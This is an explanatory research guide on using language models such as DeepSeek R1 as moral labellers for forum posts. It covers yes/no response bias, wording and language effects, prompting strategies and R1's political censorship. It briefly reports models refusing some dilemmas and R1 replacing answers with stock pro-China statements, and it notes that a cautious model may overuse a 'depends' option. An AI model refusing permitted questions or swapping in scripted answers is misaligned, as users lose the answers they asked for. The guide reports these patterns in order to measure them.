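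A model marketed for safety work may still be the wrong tool. Llama Guard, a Meta classifier trained on its own list of harms, scored 0.14 on the random posts, against 0.44 for the general model it was built on, and it still scored lower when given Bluesky's full policy. A classifier that takes its policy from the prompt is a better choice. Some recent ones also shorten or skip their reasoning. *SingGuard* (2026) makes the reasoning trace optional, and *LPG* (2026) limits it to three fixed stages.

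### Matching the model to the target

None of these studies tests whether a long trace brings labels closer to public opinion, so if that is the target, it is sensible to start without one. The argument for a trace is strongest when the rules interact, or when a person will read the reasoning to decide whether an answer is defensible. R1's reasoning can't be turned off, so it produces a full trace for every label. The small distilled models run on one GPU and are better than Llama 3.1 8B at counting people in front of a car, but they have few other advantages as labellers.

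The token figures below come from the studies above and serve only as a guide, because length varies with the model and the text.

| Target | Model to try first | Why | Cost per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a stated population thinks | A newer open model with reasoning off | V3.1 kept 92 of 100 verdicts when Madur switched reasoning on | No reasoning tokens; a few for the label |
| Which moral values a text involves | An instruct model, all labels in one prompt | Chen and colleagues got worse results from a small distilled model, and from asking GPT-4o-mini for reasons | No reasoning tokens; one short JSON answer |
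| A few separate written rules | gpt-oss-safeguard, one rule per request | The 120B version did better this way in the test by Zhang and colleagues | One request and one trace per rule |
| A long policy with exceptions | DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning on, whole policy in the prompt | 30.1% exact matches, against 2.0% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | About 2,800 input tokens for 29 rules and a conversation, plus the trace |
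| A morally defensible answer | Full R1, or a newer open model with reasoning on | The trace gives a reader an argument to assess | 912 reasoning tokens on average for V3.1 and 2,639 for Qwen3.5; for R1, count them in a pilot |

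## Wording the question and the answer options

Some models tend to choose "yes" over "no", or the reverse, whatever the question, and some tend to choose whichever answer the prompt lists first. So if a model answers "yes" to "Was it wrong for the writer to keep the full fee?", it may not be judging that the writer did wrong. From a single yes/no question, a researcher can't tell whether the answer came from the model's verdict, the word itself or its position in the prompt. Separating these requires asking the same thing in several ways.

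### Separating stance from response bias

The simplest check is to ask the opposite question too. Suppose a researcher asks a model "Do you approve of the writer keeping the fee?" 100 times and gets "yes" 70 times, which looks like approval. The researcher then asks "Do you oppose the writer keeping the fee?" 100 times and gets "yes" 60 times. Someone who had asked only the second question would report opposition.

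To compare the two, turn both counts into endorsement rates, the share of answers that favour the conduct. Under the first wording "yes" favours it, so p1 = 0.70. Under the second "no" favours it, so p2 = 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. Then:

z = p1 + p2 − 1 = 0.70 + 0.40 − 1 = 0.10

b = p1 − p2 = 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30

The stance, z, runs from −1 (the model rejects the conduct under both wordings) to +1 (it endorses the conduct under both). The response bias, b, is zero when both wordings give the same endorsement rate, positive when the model tends to answer "yes" and negative when it tends to answer "no". This model's stance of 0.10 shows very slight approval, and its bias is three times as large. That stance corresponds to an average endorsement rate of 55%, well below the 70% from the first question alone.

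These formulas come from Huang's *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which builds on a finding by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025). Cheung and colleagues asked models whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. The models too often answered yes to both or no to both. Huang reports that this effect was far larger than framing effects in people and was stable across repeated runs.

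A mirrored pair shows that there is a bias but not where it comes from. When the prompt ends "Answer yes or no", the bias could come from the word "yes" or from its position as the first option. Printing "no or yes" in half the prompts separates the two effects. Suppose b is 0.30 with "yes" first and 0.10 with "no" first. The first figure is the word effect plus the position effect, and the second is the word effect minus the position effect. The word effect is therefore (0.30 + 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.20, and the position effect is (0.30 − 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.10.

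"Yes" is both a word and an affirmative verdict, so a model might tend to affirm whatever the question proposes even if it doesn't favor the word. Huang tested for this by replacing the words with letters ("A" for yes, "B" for no), then varying what each letter meant, the order of the letters, and whether the wording was "approve" or "oppose". Averaging over all eight combinations cancels the effects of stance, letter preference and position, leaving a preference for the affirmative verdict, which Huang calls verdict attachment.

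### Word, position and verdict effects in ten models

Huang ran this crossed experiment on 20 established dilemmas about sacrifice, omission, redistribution and assisted dying. He tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families at different reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations. There were about 1.35 million trials, each a fresh question at temperature 1. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main comparison uses the other 18.

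The three configurations below all ran without reasoning. Negative numbers mean a pull towards "no", towards the last option or towards the negative verdict.

| Model | b with "yes" printed first | Word effect | Position effect | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | about −0.05 | +0.42 |

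Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to almost everything, so it would seem strict to a researcher who asked only "Do you approve?" and permissive to one who asked only "Do you oppose?" Its bias came from the wording and position of the answer options, and it showed no detectable attachment to either verdict.

A neutral judge could honestly answer "no" to both questions about the dog-walker, whose conduct was partly fine and partly not. That doesn't explain Sonnet 4.5's answers well, though, because its tendency to answer "no" fell sharply when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary labels and kept the questions the same. A neutral model should have kept rejecting both under the new labels too.

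By contrast, GPT-5.6 Luna would pass the mirrored-question test because its b was close to zero, but it had the largest verdict attachment in the study. A bias towards the word "no" may have cancelled out its tendency to affirm.

The figure of +0.42 comes from mirrored pairs that Huang made by changing one verb, "approve" to "oppose". When Huang rewrote the whole question in a follow-up to ask about the alternative course of action, Luna's verdict attachment fell to +0.13, with an interval that included zero, and its word effect went from almost zero to −0.29. The two Claude models' word effects also grew under this change. The size of each effect therefore depends on both the model and the way the question is mirrored, so a value of b measured with one pair of wordings may not hold for another.

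All 23 configurations had at least one effect whose 95% interval excluded zero. With this many unadjusted comparisons, some of the smaller effects probably arose by chance, but the effects of −0.70 and +0.42 are not borderline. In the yes/no questions, both Gemini models favoured the first option, while every Claude model with a sizeable position effect favoured the last, so no standard correction would work for all the models.

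### Why contested posts suffer most

Response bias has little room to act when a model is sure of its answer. Huang describes this with a logistic curve:

endorsement rate = σ((θ ± m) ÷ s)

Here σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's stance, measured with separate rating questions. m is how far the wording shifts the stance, and s is how gradually the model moves from rejecting to endorsing. The plus sign applies to one wording and the minus sign to its mirror image.

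With m = 0.1 and s = 0.2, the two wordings give endorsement rates of 62% and 38% for a case on which the model is evenly balanced (θ = 0), a gap of 24 points. For a case that the model clearly favours (θ = 0.8), the rates are 99% and 97%, a gap of only 2 points, even though the model's susceptibility is the same.

A pilot has to include posts that people would argue about. If most of the posts describe obvious wrongs, b will be near zero and the prompt will look safe. Gemini 3 Flash looked nearly unbiased in Huang's averages partly because only three of the 18 dilemmas were close calls for it.

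One possible correction is to measure the average bias once and subtract it from every later result. Huang tried something close to this with Claude Haiku 4.5 and ten new dilemmas, predicting the bias before collecting any yes/no answers. The predicted average word effect of −0.44 was close to the observed −0.49, but the correlation between prediction and result across individual dilemmas was only 0.20. An average correction may therefore fix the percentage of posts labelled "wrong", but it won't show which labels to change.

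Repeating one wording doesn't help much either, because averaging the answers reduces random variation between runs but not the bias from the wording. For the rating questions, Huang compared the variation between equivalent wordings with the variation between repeated runs of a single wording. In the median configuration, random variation between runs accounted for less than 10% of the spread.

### What reasoning changes

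Reasoning reduced the largest biases. Compared with the same models without reasoning, b moved towards zero by 0.70 in Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 in Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 in Claude Opus 5. It did not remove every kind of bias:

- In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning cut the position effect from −0.13 to −0.02, but the word effect persisted.
- In GPT-5.6 Luna, b stayed the same as reasoning effort rose, while verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.32 and then 0.22.
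- In GPT-5.4 mini, b rose from 0.01 to 0.19 at low effort and was still 0.11 at high effort.

Asking for reasoning also didn't guarantee that the model would produce any. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of calls, and with a budget of 8,000 tokens it produced a median of seven. Users of models with a reasoning switch should therefore count the reasoning tokens they get.

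Huang's panel has no DeepSeek model, so it provides no estimates of word, position or verdict effects for R1. The closest evidence comes from a smaller collection on two open models, for which Huang read the answer probabilities directly. In Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, extended reasoning cut the spread between equivalent wordings from 0.40 to 0.18, although a verdict attachment of 0.29 remained with Chinese answer labels. In NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano, reasoning left the spread about the same and increased the bias on two-option questions. These mixed results don't justify assuming that R1's long reasoning trace protects it from wording effects. A pilot with mirrored questions would show whether it does for a particular set of posts.

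### Answers without a code

If yes/no answers cause the trouble, one remedy is to ask open-ended questions instead. Huang gave the models a dilemma with two possible courses of action and asked them to say in their own words what they would do. A second model then labeled each response with the course chosen, or as having no clear choice.

According to two judge models from different families, 97.5% of the 23,035 responses committed to a course of action. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the responses they both scored, and they never assigned opposite courses to a response that both classified as committed. For each dilemma, the stance from these answers had a median correlation of 0.87 with the stance from the rating questions, and an equally high correlation with z from the mirrored questions.

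Labelling forum posts is likely to be harder. The judges had an easy task because each dilemma had two distinct courses and the prompt required the model to choose one. They still disagreed only about whether the model had chosen a course at all, and mixed answers, which are likely for the dog-walker's post, would cause many more such disagreements. Still, the method suits R1, which is weak at structured output, and its main expense is a second, cheap model call per answer.

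Rating scales are another option. Huang's prompts asked for a rating of how morally acceptable each of the two courses of action was, for instance from 0 to 10, and the difference between the ratings gave the stance. Across equivalent rating questions, the stance varied by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to +1, while b in the yes/no questions reached 0.91. A rating also distinguishes a mild fault from a serious one, but the researcher has to decide which number counts as "wrong".

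### "Should" and "should not"

DeepSeek does appear in a simpler test. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas from seven fields, including medicine, finance and war. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. The model had to agree or disagree with a proposal, which came in four versions:

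1. He should rob the store.
2. He should not rob the store.
3. He should save his daughter even if he must rob the store.
4. He should not save his daughter if he must rob the store.

Each model answered every version 30 times at temperature 0.7. Elkins and Chun counted agreement with the positive versions and disagreement with the negative ones as endorsement of the act. Their sensitivity index is the highest endorsement rate across the four versions minus the lowest. It is 0 if wording makes no difference and 1 if the verdict reverses completely.

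| Model | Sensitivity index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.18 | 0.03–0.36 |
| Grok 4.1 with reasoning | 0.20 | 0.06–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.21 | 0.08–0.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.34 | 0.11–0.64 |
| Grok 4.1 without reasoning | 0.47 | 0.25–0.71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.49–0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.86 | 0.71–1.00 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 did comparatively well, but its rate still moved by about a fifth of the scale. The score applies to V3.2, not R1. It also measures more than negation, because versions 3 and 4 add a goal and a condition, and the index uses the highest and lowest rates across all four versions.

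The simple pair, versions 1 and 2, is easier to interpret. Elkins and Chun report average rates for three groups of models, and the formulas for z and b apply directly to those averages. The last two columns below are calculated from the rounded rates.

| Group | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" | Stance (z) | Response bias (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 23% | +0.01 | −0.53 |
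| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% | −0.41 | −0.09 |
| Four Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 79% | −0.42 | +0.16 |

The small models disagreed with about three quarters of the proposals, whether the proposal was that someone should do something or should not, and averaged over the dilemmas they expressed no stance. Elkins and Chun write that these models, when told that someone should not do something, endorse doing it more than three times out of four, but the figures show only a general tendency to disagree. Human coders likewise found that many of the recorded endorsements were not genuine. The other two groups of models rejected the proposed acts on the whole and had much smaller biases, in opposite directions.

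The unstable "open-source" group contained only models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 also have open weights but were counted as Chinese commercial models, so the result doesn't show that open models in general are unstable. The 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 is within the unstable group's size range, so anyone planning to use it should test it first.

The index for Grok 4.1 was 0.47 without reasoning and 0.20 with it, which suggests that reasoning helps. But the intervals overlap, and the response format may have exaggerated the difference. The format required the decision before the reasons, so only the reasoning version could work through the case before deciding.

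Setting the temperature to zero did not help. On the seven models that Elkins and Chun tested this way, the index rose by 0.13, though they calculated it with an older method and trust only the direction of the change. A rise is expected, because at zero temperature a model always gives its likelier answer. If it would otherwise endorse an act 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another, those rates become 100% and 0%, and the gap grows from 0.2 to 1. Repeated runs also agree with each other at zero temperature, which can make a wording effect look like a firm conviction.

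"Should" and "should not" are also an awkward pair of answer options, because many acts are neither required nor forbidden. Someone may reasonably reject both "she should lend him the money" and "she should not lend him the money". Elkins and Chun acknowledge this and found almost no responses that rejected both, but their dilemmas were far more dramatic than most forum posts. For everyday conduct, "wrong" and "acceptable" work better because fewer acts fall between them.

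### Option names and order

Labelling the options with letters or case numbers also introduces bias. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral answers. They concluded that earlier studies' conclusions about models' moral judgements could not stand, because the presentation of the options had confounded the results.

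Order also matters when a model compares two acts. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two short descriptions was morally worse. The descriptions covered seven kinds of wrong, such as unfairness and disloyalty, in six sets of differing severity. Reversing the order of each pair changed the ranking in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set. The DeepSeek model kept its ranking in one of the six sets, and GPT-5.2, the most stable model, kept its ranking in three.

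Those numbers look worse than they are, because a ranking of seven wrongs rests on 21 comparisons and can change when a single near-tie flips. Wasson and colleagues also ran all five models without reasoning and read the probabilities of the first token, so the result is weak evidence about the answers R1 gives after a long trace. But some of the changes were large. In one of Grok's sets, a type of harm went from the most serious wrong to the second least serious.

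Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all sets and both orders. Four of the five models then had a consistent ranking, with much the same wrongs at the top and bottom. For DeepSeek, GPT-5.2 and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Averaging over swapped options is still the right way to cancel a position effect, but the spreadsheet should also keep the separate answers so that b can be reported beside z.

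### Changes that ought to matter

Some changes to a prompt should change the verdict. If the dog-walker had messaged the neighbour about the short walk, a good judge would probably no longer criticise the dog-walker for keeping quiet about it. So a researcher has to distinguish changes of wording from changes of context, which alter the facts of the case.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, varied the context of 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, writing up to three variants of each. One variant spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, another described the victim's suffering vividly, and the third replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. They put each version to 22 models 60 times, using three question formats and both option orders, so that wording effects would largely cancel.

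Support for breaking the rule rose in nearly all the models, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The stated benefits had the largest effect on the DeepSeek models, as on most others. Among 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas, close relationships had the largest effect (12 points), followed by suffering (11) and benefits (8).

Whether such a shift is a fault depends on what the label is for. If it is meant to predict what people think, the model's answers should shift when people's do, and by about as much. DeepSeek-V3 matched the survey's broad verdict on 60% of the unmodified dilemmas. Its shifts correlated with people's at 0.34 for benefits, 0.41 for suffering and 0.32 for relationships, but with 20 dilemmas, correlations of that size could be due to chance. If the label is meant to apply a written rule that doesn't mention family, a relative in the story should make no difference.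 If the aim is a defensible answer, the model may take the relationship into account, provided its argument explains why the relationship matters.

It is less clear whether reasoning makes models more responsive to context. *The Morality of Probability* (2025), which compared six US and Chinese models on 18 dilemmas, reports that models with reasoning were more sensitive to context. Sauter and Schirmer turned reasoning off for their main results and found only marginal differences when they turned it on. Their result is better evidence about the effect of reasoning because they compared the same models with reasoning on and off, while *The Morality of Probability* compared different models.

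A labelling prompt can accidentally suggest that a moral decision is being observed or made with others. Wu and Deng (2025) varied these two conditions in *What Counts Underlying LLMs' Moral Dilemma Judgments?*, testing Qwen-1.5-14B, Llama3-8B and a model they call DeepSeek-R1. The DeepSeek model was more inclined than the other two to choose action over inaction, but this tendency changed when the decision was collaborative. Qwen followed moral norms less closely under observation. Opening a prompt with "You are part of a review panel" or "Experts will check your answer" may therefore affect the verdict. It is safer to leave such sentences out unless the social setting is part of the case.

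### What prompting strategies are worth

Researchers often try to improve moral labels by making the prompt more elaborate. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani et al., 2026) compared ten prompting strategies on four models, including DeepSeek-V3.1. The simplest prompt was the question alone. Others added five worked examples (few-shot), asked for reasoning before the answer (chain of thought, or CoT), asked for a short plan (plan-and-solve), assigned the model a role, or asked it to reason from values or first principles. The two most elaborate had the model correct itself or work through a thought experiment in several stages.

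Three of the tests concern moral judgement. ETHICS contains short everyday scenarios that are either acceptable or unacceptable. Scruples contains real posts from a Reddit advice forum, with five possible labels: the poster is at fault, the other person is, both are, nobody is, or there isn't enough information. The third test has 200 pairs of ETHICS scenarios that differ by a small edit. Only half of the edits should change the label, so the set directly tests whether a model distinguishes wording from context.

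The table gives the best strategy for each model. For the edited pairs, it shows the smallest change in accuracy after the edit.

| Model | ETHICS accuracy | Scruples accuracy | Change on edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.92 (few-shot CoT) | 0.59 (first principles) | −0.04 (plan-and-solve) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.96 (plan-and-solve) | 0.60 (role) | −0.02 (role) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.94 (few-shot) | 0.66 (few-shot CoT) | −0.04 (first principles) |
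| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.93 (plan-and-solve) | 0.60 (few-shot CoT) | −0.02 (values) |

The last column omits Claude's result with self-correction, where accuracy rose by 0.09 after the edits only because it had been poor before them.

No prompting strategy was best in every case, and the top ones often scored almost the same. On ETHICS, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.92 with worked examples, whether or not the prompt asked for reasoning, and 0.91 with a plan. On Scruples, its top three strategies scored between 0.58 and 0.59. The choice of strategy mattered more for Gemini on Scruples, where it scored 0.60 with worked examples and reasoning and 0.49 with its next-best strategy. The models answered each question once at zero temperature, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little.

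The two multi-stage strategies were less accurate than plan-and-solve and few-shot CoT on all three tests, and the differences were statistically significant across the four models together. The multi-stage strategies often used more than 2,500 tokens per ETHICS scenario and sometimes about 13,000, while Claude's best prompt used 459. Part of the accuracy gap may come from the program that searched for the label, since a long response contains more text that it could misread. Thomas and colleagues also note that they tested one template per strategy, so a better self-correction prompt might do better.

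Worked examples carry some risk. Thomas and colleagues took them from the same datasets as the test questions, so the examples could teach a model a particular forum's standards. That is useful for predicting the forum's opinion, but if the goal is a defensible answer, it just teaches the labeller to agree with the forum. Worked examples may also work poorly with R1. DeepSeek reports in its paper on the model that few-shot prompting consistently lowered R1's performance, and recommends a plain description of the task instead.

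### A prompt pattern to start from

These results support a short prompt in mirrored versions. For the dog-walker, the first version could read:

> [The post]
>
> Was it wrong for the writer to keep the full fee without telling the neighbour?
>
> First explain in a few sentences what counts for and against. Then finish with one of these sentences:
>
> It was wrong.
>
> It was acceptable.
>
> It depends on a fact that the post doesn't give: [name the fact].

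The mirrored version only replaces "wrong" with "acceptable" in the question. Swapping the order of the first two answers in each version gives four versions in total. For an opinion label, the question is whether most people in a named population would call the conduct wrong (mirrored: acceptable). For a rule label, it is whether the post breaks the rule (mirrored: complies with it).

The answer options are full sentences instead of "yes", "no" or letters because Huang, as well as Oh and Demberg, found that such codes affect the answer. The reasons come before the verdict because Samway and colleagues got noticeably different choices when models had to decide first. R1 reasons first anyway, so for R1 this instruction mainly produces a short summary that a person can read. The third answer keeps a model from having to guess, as the "not enough information" label does in Scruples. A cautious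 model may use it too often, so the pilot should compare how often the model and people choose it.

The pattern of answers also helps to identify the fault:

| Question asks if it was | First option | Steady verdict | Affirms the question | Favours the first option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| wrong | acceptable | wrong | wrong | acceptable |
| acceptable | wrong | wrong | acceptable | wrong |
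| acceptable | acceptable | wrong | acceptable | acceptable |

Only the steady column supports the label "wrong". The other two each contain two votes for each side, which a carelessly written program might record as "mixed", although neither shows a moral view. Random sampling can produce the same patterns by chance in a single post, so these patterns are convincing only when they recur across many posts or repeated runs.

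There is some evidence for each part of this prompt, but none for the combination. Elkins and Chun recommend asking both ways and flagging disagreements, but they list the benefit as untested. Asking four versions would also use four times as many reasoning tokens as asking one, or about 3,650 per post at the 912 per answer that Madur measured for DeepSeek-V3.1.

To reduce the number of runs, a researcher can try all four versions on a few hundred posts, including plenty of contested ones. If b is close to zero for those posts, one version will probably be enough for the rest. If it isn't, randomly assigning one of the four versions to each remaining post will keep the bias from pushing the totals in one direction, but it won't show which individual labels are wrong. Posts that each need a reliable label still need all four versions.

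## Prompt language, national norms and the people described

All four versions of the dog-walker question contain the same post, in the same language, about the same people. If the language or a detail about one of the people biases the verdict, it biases all four versions the same way on every rerun. The labels can then look stable and still depend on something that shouldn't matter. To find such an error, a researcher has to change the language or that detail and see whether the verdict changes.

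### The Defining Issues Test in English and Chinese

The psychologist James Rest published the Defining Issues Test (DIT) in 1979. It builds on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral thinking develops from self-interest, through social convention, to universal principles. The respondent reads a dilemma and decides what the character should do. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024) gives the example of Timmy, who finds a bug in his employer's software but has a friend's wedding to attend. The respondent then reads 12 considerations, such as whether Timmy will lose his job, and ranks the four that mattered most. Each consideration belongs to one of Kohlberg's stages.

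The usual scoring gives 4 points to the top-ranked consideration and 3, 2 and 1 to the next three. The score is the percentage of these 10 points that went to considerations of universal principle. Someone who ranks one such consideration first and another third gets 6 points, or 60%.

Marjanović and colleagues gave the test to R1, which scored 35 in English and 29 in Chinese. They cite earlier GPT-4 scores of 55.68 and 49.44. They place R1 somewhere between self-preservation and social convention, and conclude that its reasoning abilities do not lead it to prefer more universal principles.

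The scores suggest that R1 favoured principled considerations less than GPT-4 had, and a little less in Chinese than in English. The rest of the interpretation is weaker. Under the usual scoring, a 35 means that 35% of the points went to principled considerations. The other 65% could all have gone to social convention and none to self-preservation. GPT-4 is also a poor comparison for the effect of reasoning, because it differs from R1 in many other ways. DeepSeek-V3 would have been a better choice because it has the same base model as R1. Both models scored about six points lower in Chinese, so the drop is not peculiar to DeepSeek.

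The DIT also can't show whether a model gives good verdicts, because it scores only the choice of reasons. Two respondents who disagree about whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife can get the same score. The scale ranks universal principles above loyalty and social duty, and a researcher who picks a labeller by its DIT score has accepted that ranking, perhaps without noticing. The dilemmas have circulated for decades, so a model may have been trained on discussions of them. Outsiders can't check R1's answers, because the test's copyright prevented Marjanović and colleagues from publishing them.

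### Collective values and appeals to Chinese policy

R1's answers are more informative than its scores. Marjanović and colleagues added four dilemmas about conflicts between personal and social commitments, then compared R1's responses in English and Chinese. In Chinese, R1 tended to favour minimising collective harm, professional duty over personal trust, and social norms over individual needs, while in English it tended the other way on all three.

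That seems to conflict with another of their findings, that R1 puts professional fidelity and social responsibility above kindness and autonomy in both languages. Perhaps the English answers lean towards the individual only in comparison with the Chinese ones. The researchers based both findings on their reading of the responses, without counts, so it is hard to tell how strong either tendency is.

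In one dilemma about two invented countries, Auroria has clean energy and must decide whether to share its technology with Gondoria, an old rival that still burns fossil fuels. Asked in Chinese, R1 said it should, but much of its response was about China's commitment to global cooperation and green development, even though the question doesn't mention China. Marjanović and colleagues often found such references in R1's Chinese responses, particularly when a dilemma involved national policy or ethical duties.

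A labeller that does this may still get the verdict right, and a program that records only "yes" would hide the problem. But the reasoning answers a question about Chinese policy instead of the one asked, which is a serious fault if the goal is a defensible answer.

The researchers also asked R1 open-ended questions from LLM-GLOBE, a benchmark covering nine dimensions of cultural values. Responses in Chinese showed stronger preferences for in-group loyalty and respect for hierarchy than those in English. However, R1 generally wrote 500 to 700 tokens of reasoning before answering in English, and often wrote none in Chinese. Some of the apparent cultural difference could therefore come from whether R1 reasoned before it answered. Anyone who labels Chinese posts with R1 should count the empty traces before assuming that the model reasoned about each post.

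### The language of the post and the language of the trace

A Chinese prompt normally changes both the language the model reads and the language it reasons in. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) separated the two by also testing mixed conditions, such as an English post with reasoning in Chinese. They used 847 dilemmas from Reddit's r/AmItheAsshole forum and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese benchmark. Nine of the 13 models, including R1-0528, completed all four combinations of input and reasoning language.

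In one of the Reddit cases, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend, a recovering addict, unless she takes a paternity test. The same model condemned the parents in English and supported them in Chinese.

On the Reddit posts, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of "wrong" verdicts by an average of 7.2 percentage points, while changing the language of the post shifted it by 3.5. The figures for the Chinese dilemmas were nearly the same, at 6.9 and 3.3. Most models were more lenient when both languages were Chinese than when both were English.

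Counting the individual verdicts that changed gives a different result. The ratio below is the number of changes caused by the reasoning language divided by the number caused by the post's language.

| Model | Highest share of verdicts changed | Ratio, Reddit posts | Ratio, Chinese dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 21B | 36.5% | 1.15 | 1.08 |
| Qwen3-235B | 23.4% | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 21.0% | 0.83 | 0.58 |
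| R1-0528 | 17.4% | 1.13 | 0.86 |
| GLM-4.6 | 16.2% | 0.84 | 0.73 |

Most ratios are close to 1 or below it, so the post's language changed about as many verdicts as the reasoning language did, and sometimes more. This is probably because the post's language shifted verdicts in both directions, so the changes largely cancelled out, while the reasoning language shifted them mostly one way. A researcher who compares only the percentage of posts labelled "wrong" would miss many of the changes caused by the post's language.

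R1-0528 changed fewer verdicts than six of the other eight models. Li and colleagues class it as "coherent" and suggest that standard testing may suffice for it. That seems generous, because their cutoff of 21% is just the median of the nine models, and at R1-0528's rate, about 1,700 of 10,000 labels would depend on the language. Some of the changes may be noise, though, since each model judged each case only once per condition.

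The figures for reasoning language also need care because the instruction told the model it was a native speaker who thinks only in the given language, which suggests a persona as well as a language. Models followed it almost perfectly when asked to reason in Chinese about an English post. When they were asked to reason in English about a Chinese post, compliance ranged from 0% to 97% and was lowest among the Chinese models. The Chinese traces were also about a quarter as long as the English ones. Among the more compliant models, the reasoning language still affected the "wrong" rate 1.6 times as much as the post's language did. A check with Google Translate found much the same pattern, so the translations are unlikely to have caused it.

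Li and colleagues also checked which moral considerations, such as harm or loyalty, predicted a harsh verdict. The ranking of these considerations changed little between languages (an average rank correlation of 0.88). The models mostly applied similar priorities in each language but used a different threshold for calling someone wrong.

That threshold was already off in both datasets. On average, the 13 models called 39.6% of the Reddit posters wrong, while the forum's users called 53.6% wrong. On the Chinese dilemmas, the figures were 29.7% and 50%. Reddit's commenters are self-selected and don't represent any national public. But for predicting that forum's verdicts, the models were 14 points too lenient, and asking them again would not have revealed this.

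### Why a Chinese prompt doesn't report Chinese opinion

A researcher might try to use these shifts, for example by prompting a model in Chinese to learn what Chinese speakers think of the dog-walker.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared models' moral judgments in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The verdicts changed with the language, but the reasoning stayed fairly similar, and utilitarian reasoning dominated in five of the six. The values that the models associated with each language matched those measured in the corresponding communities only sparsely and inconsistently, so a verdict that changes with the prompt language does not necessarily reflect local values.

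On a few questions that Marjanović and colleagues wrote, R1 referred to Indian traditions when asked in Hindi and to Chinese norms when asked in Chinese. But mentioning a tradition is much easier than predicting how many of its members would condemn an act, so opinion labels still need to be checked against survey data, whatever the prompt's language.

### Political content in the weights and in the hosted service

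Moral questions about ordinary life sometimes involve politics. A forum user might write, "My cousin organised a vigil for the Tiananmen protesters, and I told the police where he lives." A moral labeller should judge what the user did, but R1 may return a refusal or a patriotic statement.

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 English prompts on which R1 did one of these two things. About 90% came from Reddit and Twitter, so they resemble the material that researchers label. The team removed any prompt that GPT-4o, o3-mini-high or Llama-3-8B-Instruct flagged as unsafe, so the set leaves out questions that most models would refuse.

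When R1 censors a response, its trace is empty. In 97.3% of cases it then gives a stock answer favourable to China, and in the other 2.7% it plainly refuses. Naseh and colleagues wrote 30 new questions for each of 96 sensitive topics to estimate how common this censorship is. R1 censored its answers to every question on 66 of the topics and to more than 90% of the questions on 86. The lowest rate, 67%, was for the Great Leap Forward.

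Naseh and colleagues report that the behaviour persists when people download R1 and run it privately, so at least part of it comes from the weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes additional filters in DeepSeek's official app that interrupt or overwrite responses on sensitive topics. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 on 646 sensitive topics through DeepSeek's programming interface, and some requests returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer.

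The form of the failure gives some indication of its source:

| What comes back | Likely source |
|---|---|
| An error message, or a response that the service overwrites | DeepSeek's hosted service |
| An empty trace, then a refusal or a stock statement about China | R1's weights |
| An empty trace, then an ordinary answer | Common for R1 in Chinese, and no sign of censorship by itself |

Switching to a downloaded copy should remove only the failures in the first row. Independent groups have edited R1's weights to remove the political behaviour, and *Six misconceptions about large language models* notes that they report little loss on benchmarks. However, an edited copy is a different model, so its moral labels need to be checked separately.

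R1's update, R1-0528, is no less censored. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (December 2025) reports that it was the most censored Chinese model the US government's AI testing centre had examined. Its Chinese answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points in the test. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, on an earlier set of questions, the centre found such talking points in 12% of DeepSeek-V3.1's Chinese answers and 5% of its English ones, compared with 2 to 3% for US models. The question sets differ, so V3.1's lower figure doesn't show that it is an improvement on R1-0528.

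Other Chinese models share this problem. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* put 145 political questions to models from inside and outside China. The Chinese models refused far more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. The gap was smaller on less sensitive questions. Models from elsewhere may not be neutral either. Fortune (2026) describes research that found more than three million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, and examined how China's controlled media may influence models through such data.

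### What the distilled models inherit

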